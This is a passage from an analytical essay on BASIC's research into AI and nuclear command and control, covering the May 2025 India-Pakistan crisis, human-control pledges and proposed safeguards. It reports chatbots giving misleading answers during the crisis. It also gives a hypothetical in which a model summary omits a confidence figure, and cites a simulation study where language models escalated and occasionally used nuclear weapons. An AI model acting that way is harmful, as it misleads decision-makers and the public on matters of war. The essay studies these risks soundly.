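This is sensible advice, but Repussard and colleagues recognise two difficulties. India says it develops these technologies mainly because of China, so a concession that reassured Pakistan could leave India more exposed to China. And some participants thought the two countries distrust each other for good reason, because their interests clash, in which case reassurance could be a mistake.

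Dialogue may also fail to ease a fear that is accurate. In the invented launcher example, it might help if the software did not work and its owner admitted this. If the software really could help to destroy 90% of the launchers, a frank conversation would only confirm that the other side was right to be afraid. Giving up some of the capability might help, but that is much more to ask than empathy.

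### The May 2025 crisis

A few weeks after BASIC published the final report, India and Pakistan had their most severe military confrontation since their 1971 war. On 22 April 2025, attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May.

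*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with experts and former diplomats and military personnel from India and Pakistan. The interviewees disagreed even about when the crisis began, but they shared the belief that escalation was controllable and that neither side had much reason to use nuclear weapons first. McClafferty argues that this confidence made both governments more willing to take risks with conventional weapons.

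McClafferty borrows a framework from Mark Bell and Julia McDonald, who classify nuclear crises by the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. AI could plausibly worsen both, because a state that feared losing its mobile missiles would have more reason to use them first, and faster operations would make escalation harder to control. By McClafferty's account, both sides in May 2025 still thought they were in the safest of the four categories, with little incentive to strike first and good control over escalation.

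They may have been too confident. In *Reimagining the Perils of Brinkmanship in South Asia*, Jaffery highlights McClafferty's concern about India's strikes on the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's NC3 infrastructure. She thinks that those strikes, the pace of events and the chance of technical failures or misperceptions could have led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side unknowingly crosses a line the other has drawn. For instance, Pakistan might have mistaken an attack on an airfield for an attack on its nuclear command. That danger comes from geography and ordinary missiles, and would exist without AI.

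AI's role is much clearer in the false information that spread during the fighting. Neog, who directs an Indian research institute and is a fellow of BASIC, describes fabricated videos of Indian leaders, including Prime Minister Narendra Modi, apologising to Pakistan, and a fake audio clip of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. South Asian Voices reports that Grok and other chatbots gave inaccurate or misleading answers about the crisis. Neog also noticed social media posts that seemed to be AI-written, though she is too confident that online detectors can easily identify such posts.

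Much of the false information had nothing to do with AI. Neog mentions footage from other wars and video games, and false rumours on WhatsApp during a blackout in Jammu that food and fuel were running out. A fact-checker quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* said that a month's worth of misinformation appeared on social media within hours, and that many of the falsehoods also reached TV. According to South Asian Voices, censorship made the problem worse, because both governments blocked channels or accounts that might have challenged their own side's propaganda.

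Other accounts confirm the scale of the false information. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls its levels unprecedented, and the Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) found that it increased steadily across social media platforms. Neog does not estimate how much of the false information AI produced.

Neog suggests that governments' loss of control over information could confuse the signals they send each other. This is plausible. If many Indians had believed that Pakistan's prime minister had conceded defeat, for example, a ceasefire would have been harder to justify to the Indian public. But she presents this only as a possibility and gives no case of a leader or commander acting on a deepfake. Jaffery discusses AI-enabled weapons only as a feature of future crises. Neither article shows that AI affected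 a military decision in May 2025.

Participants in Manama had feared that a deepfake could start a crisis. This crisis started with a real massacre. It ended when the two militaries agreed a ceasefire over an existing hotline, after diplomacy that included the United States, and the deepfakes did not prevent the ceasefire. So far, the crisis is good evidence that AI can mislead the public and the press during a nuclear crisis, but very little evidence that it misleads the people who give the orders. The deepfakes might still have influenced decisions in ways that neither government has disclosed, and they will probably be more convincing next time.

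## What human control does BASIC ask for, and how was its case received?

BASIC itself does not seem to have said what human control over nuclear weapons should consist of. The closest statement is in the 2021 paper, where Anand and colleagues call effective human oversight "of critical importance in the nuclear realm". They worry that opaque software and automation bias could undermine it. They want states to use AI carefully in early warning, but they do not ask for a ban or for a pledge that only people will order a launch. Such a pledge would do little about their main worry, since it would not change the warning software.

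### What the 2021 paper recommends

The paper addresses its recommendations to diplomats and decision-makers. These are the main ones, with the risk that each is meant to reduce.

| Recommendation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Be conservative about when and where to use deep learning | Governments rush in a system whose behaviour they cannot predict |
| Test it under the broadest conditions it is likely to face | The network fails on unfamiliar input |
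| Train everyone who will work with it | Operators misunderstand how it is likely to behave |
| Allow independent oversight | Not stated, but presumably that developers and commanders approve their own work |
| Maintain crisis channels and named contacts | Rivals misread each other |
| Notify other states of missile launches | A test looks like an attack, or a fault in the warning system goes unnoticed |
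| Depend less on forces on high alert | A false alarm leads to a launch before anyone finds the mistake |
| Set up a UN group of experts | No forum reviews new technologies regularly |

Launch notifications look like the best idea on the list. Some pairs of states already exchange them, and Anand and colleagues want a multilateral system. They point out that the notices would give states another way to check how well their warning systems work. If a rival announces 200 launches over several years and the software detects 198 of them, engineers know it misses about 1% of ordinary launches. Like any record of single launches, this would not show how the software would perform in a mass attack. The notices also have to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway had told Russia about a scientific rocket in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President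 Boris Yeltsin.

The testing proposal is harder to carry out. The paper calls for a "common task framework", which in machine learning usually means shared test data and a shared scoring rule for comparing systems. Rival states are unlikely to share data from their warning sensors, because it could reveal gaps in their coverage. Each state would probably write its own test and score its own systems.

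Independent oversight would help with that, but the paper gives it only a few words in the conclusion and leaves it out of the numbered recommendations. It does not say who the overseers would be, what they could see or whether they could stop a deployment. This is a serious gap, because without outside checks any government can describe its testing as broad and its training as thorough.

Taking forces off high alert would reduce the danger from a false alarm, whatever software produced the alarm, but it has the worst political prospects. Some states have launch-on-warning postures, meaning they are ready to fire before incoming warheads land. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find that these states appear to be holding to those postures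 more firmly.

Much of the rest of the list is about where states should talk. Anand and colleagues suggest the P5 Process (talks among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises), the treaty's review conferences, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the UN General Assembly. They mention the Group of Scientific Experts as an encouraging precedent. Its technical work at the Geneva conference contributed to the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban.

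The review conferences have since been a disappointing place to start. Those in 2022 and 2026 both ended without consensus, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. India and Pakistan, whose crises BASIC has studied most closely, never joined the treaty. The advantage of a UN expert group is that a majority of the General Assembly could create it over a nuclear power's objections, though no majority could make that power describe its warning software.

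Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might have more potential than agreements on other nuclear questions, because worry about AI has already produced some cooperation outside traditional treaty formats.

### The project on military AI

In December 2025, BASIC announced a project called "Exploring Best Practices for the Responsible Military Use of AI". In it, BASIC assumes that machines will have a role in military decisions and asks how people can remain "meaningfully in control and accountable". By comparing Canada with partner countries, BASIC plans to identify good practices and gaps in the rules, and to recommend ways to strengthen oversight and manage escalation. The project covers everything from logistics and data analysis to targeting and command, so nuclear command is at most a small part of it.

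Canada's public register of grants values the award to BASIC at 49,563 Canadian dollars and dates it from 19 September 2025 to 31 October 2026. The register also lists two topics that BASIC's announcement does not mention, which are how military AI affects climate change and how it affects diversity and inclusion. The grant is small for this range of topics, at less than a typical researcher's annual salary, so it is more likely to fund a short policy study than new experiments. The grant period is over, but BASIC does not appear to have published any findings yet.

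Canada has no nuclear weapons, but it and the United States jointly run NORAD, whose mission includes warning of missile attack. A study of how Canadian officers supervise AI could therefore be relevant to nuclear warning, if BASIC chooses to examine that subject.

### What have governments promised?

In November 2024 Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account. Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, but the text would still allow leaders to take advice from AI.

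Other governments have used different wording. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven nuclear-armed states.

| State | Position | Part of the process it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep a human "in the loop" (reaffirmed May 2026) | Informing and executing the president's decision |
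| United Kingdom and France | Maintain human control and involvement (2022) | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use |
| China | Maintain human control (2024, with the United States) | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) | Nuclear weapons generally |
| India | Decisions remain under human control (February 2026) | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
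| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" | Decisions on use |

The Russian and Indian statements of 2026 are a small advance. In October 2025, Su and colleagues described both countries, along with Israel and North Korea, as having no clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons.

"Informing" is the most demanding word in the table. Taken literally, it covers the software that turns sensor readings into a warning, but it can't mean that a person approves every step, because a radar processes far too many signals. A government that makes this promise therefore still has to say which steps are critical and what the person does at each. The 2022 joint paper by the United States, Britain and France doesn't specify either, and it never mentions AI.

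The usual terms for human control, "in the loop" and "on the loop", also help little here because they come from debates about autonomous weapons. Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine, but the machine does not have to wait for permission. A warning system selects no targets, so it is unclear what being in its loop would involve.

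A 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, gives a more practical list of what the operators of an autonomous weapon need: enough information about the system and the situation, room to exercise judgement, and the ability to limit its tasks, change its objectives or switch it off. These requirements can be applied to early warning fairly easily. For example, the power to turn the AI off is of little use if the officers on duty could not then assess an attack from the raw sensor data.

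States disagree even about whether to define human control. Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. Some governments without nuclear weapons told American diplomats in private that a promise of human control might seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it. According to Su and colleagues, this concern is why the United States dropped the promise from its 2023 political declaration on military AI.

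### How software can shape a human decision

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a promise of human control over the final decision doesn't address most of the risk. He is especially worried about AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems, because leaders may not know that it has influenced what they are told.

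In a hypothetical case, an image classifier labels some trucks leaving a missile base as mobile launchers, with 70% confidence. A language model condenses fifty reports into one page, which states that launchers are dispersing but omits the 70% figure. An analyst who is short of time passes the page on. A planning tool treats the dispersal as a fact and moves an early strike up its list of options. A general then briefs the president, who decides. The analyst, the general and the president all exercised control, but none of them could take the uncertainty into account because the summary had left it out.

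Human staff also drop caveats, and Shanahan accepts that some of these effects may not differ much from the past. However, a general can phone a human analyst and ask how sure they were. An AI model's mistakes may also affect more offices, because many may use the same model.

Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, whereas Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the United States had already begun. Shanahan's argument holds either way, since the errors can start outside the nuclear system. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is worth doing, but the president will learn very little from such a disclosure once nearly every intelligence report has involved a language model at some stage. A record of which claims came from a model, and who checked them,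 would be more useful.

The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* identifies another risk in merging the command networks for nuclear and conventional forces, as the Pentagon plans to do. A cyberattack aimed at conventional operations could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. A person would still decide how to respond, but based on a misunderstanding that the merged network had made more likely.

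### From a principle to safeguards

By 2026 many specialists had moved from calling for the principle of human control to asking how to implement it. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 commitment a valuable first step and say much work remains. In November 2026 *Arms Control Today* published *AI and Nuclear Command*, which argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn the principle into operational safeguards.

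The 2021 paper had already proposed several measures that could serve as safeguards, such as testing, training and launch notifications. Anand and colleagues leave testing and training to each state and rely on dialogue to spread good practice, whereas the 2026 article calls for states to make commitments to each other. That is a stronger demand, and compliance would be hard to check, since a government could show inspectors one version of its software and install another the next day.

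Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a simple first step. They think no such system is in operation yet, so no state would have to give one up. The ban might need to cover any platform that can carry nuclear weapons, or states could evade it by calling their drones conventional. However, it would not address warning software.

Fail-safe reviews come closer to the concerns of the 2021 paper. In such a review, a government searches its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail or be misused. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that take account of AI. A practical advantage of these reviews is that a state can do one without revealing its secrets to a rival.

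In War on the Rocks in 2024, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch and hold every system to it, with or without AI. This would give engineers a standard to work to, in place of an argument about words. But nobody can tell from the historical record whether a state meets that standard. If the chance of an accidental launch somewhere in the world had been 2% every year since 1960, the probability of going 66 years without one would still be 0.98⁶⁶, or about 26%. The absence of accidents so far is therefore compatible with both a tiny risk and an unacceptable one.

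Engineers would have to estimate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, as they do for nuclear power stations. For AI in early warning, the two most important rates are how often the network would fail in a real attack and how often officers would accept a false alarm, and nobody has measured either. A numerical limit could still help in comparing two designs, because some of the unknowns affect both.

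These proposals are also starting to include companies. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes seven principles from a conference on AI and nuclear and biological security. One requires meaningful human control of nuclear use, and another gives AI developers a duty to help anticipate risks. In 2021, Anand and colleagues asked only that private firms join the discussion.

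### The case for more AI

Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, makes the best argument for going further than the 2021 paper. He compares AI advice with what a president would have today in a missile attack, when there might be only a handful of minutes to decide and no chance to consult a large staff. Software could quickly estimate the military effects and civilian deaths from several possible responses, including ones that planners had not prepared. Ford accepts that the result might be worse than a decision made over days with many human experts, but the president would not have that much time.

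This is a fair comparison, and critics of AI in nuclear command sometimes avoid it. It is most convincing if the president must respond within minutes, but that is partly a matter of choice for a country with secure submarines. Detailed estimates may also make nuclear use look more manageable than it is. A screen showing 40,000 predicted deaths from one option and 400,000 from another may draw attention away from the option of not firing. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, already wants "rationally employable, limited options", and a tool that calculates their effects would make them easier to propose.

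There is also some evidence that language models give poor advice in a crisis. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others in which five models acted for invented countries in a simulation. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to test current models but doesn't show how they would behave.

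Messmer's case for AI is more limited. She thinks it could help leaders avoid escalation if it gives them more time, though that depends on how institutions use that time. She also sees promise in using it to verify arms control treaties. But she calls a nuclear crisis a scenario AI "cannot handle", because such crises are rare, depend on context and offer little training data. Her position is close to the 2021 paper's, except that she also wants a launch pledge. She would extend the Biden-Xi commitment to all nuclear-armed states, or have leaders make their own declarations if a joint one proves too difficult.

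Some uses are much less controversial. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities for AI in planning, predictive maintenance and keeping weapons safe and secure. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and safety.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government will hand over launch decisions to AI, least of all an authoritarian one, whose leader wants to make all important decisions personally. If so, a pledge to keep humans in control of launches would require little of leaders and change little. This is mostly persuasive, but fear of a surprise attack can make a government more willing to automate launches. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to get launch orders out if an attack killed the leadership, and reportedly considered making it fully automatic before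 leaving the last step to officers in a bunker. The pledge may therefore be worth having in case a government becomes that frightened.

### Who took notice

BASIC's work on this subject seems to have drawn little response. The Institute for Security and Technology hosts the 2021 paper on its website, which shows some interest in it. But Alexa Wehsener, one of the paper's ten authors, also co-wrote the institute's 2023 study of AI in nuclear command, so a personal connection may partly explain the hosting. The Canadian defence department has given grants to two BASIC projects, but these grants support work relevant to defence policy, partly to encourage informed public debate, and do not show that the department agrees with BASIC.

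Citations would be better evidence, but they are hard to find in the works where one would expect them. Su and colleagues' chapters on risk and human control have more than eighty footnotes. They cite nothing by BASIC, even when discussing false alarms and the May 2025 crisis, although they cite Wehsener's study for the institute. Shanahan lists nine works as examples of research on AI and nuclear stability, and none are from BASIC.

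Like the BASIC paper, Su and colleagues suggest a study through the Conference on Disarmament or the General Assembly, discussions in the same American-launched disarmament initiative, and better crisis hotlines. These ideas were common among arms control specialists before 2021, so the overlap is weak evidence of the paper's influence. It does suggest that the recommendations were sensible, and that four years later governments had still not acted on most of them.
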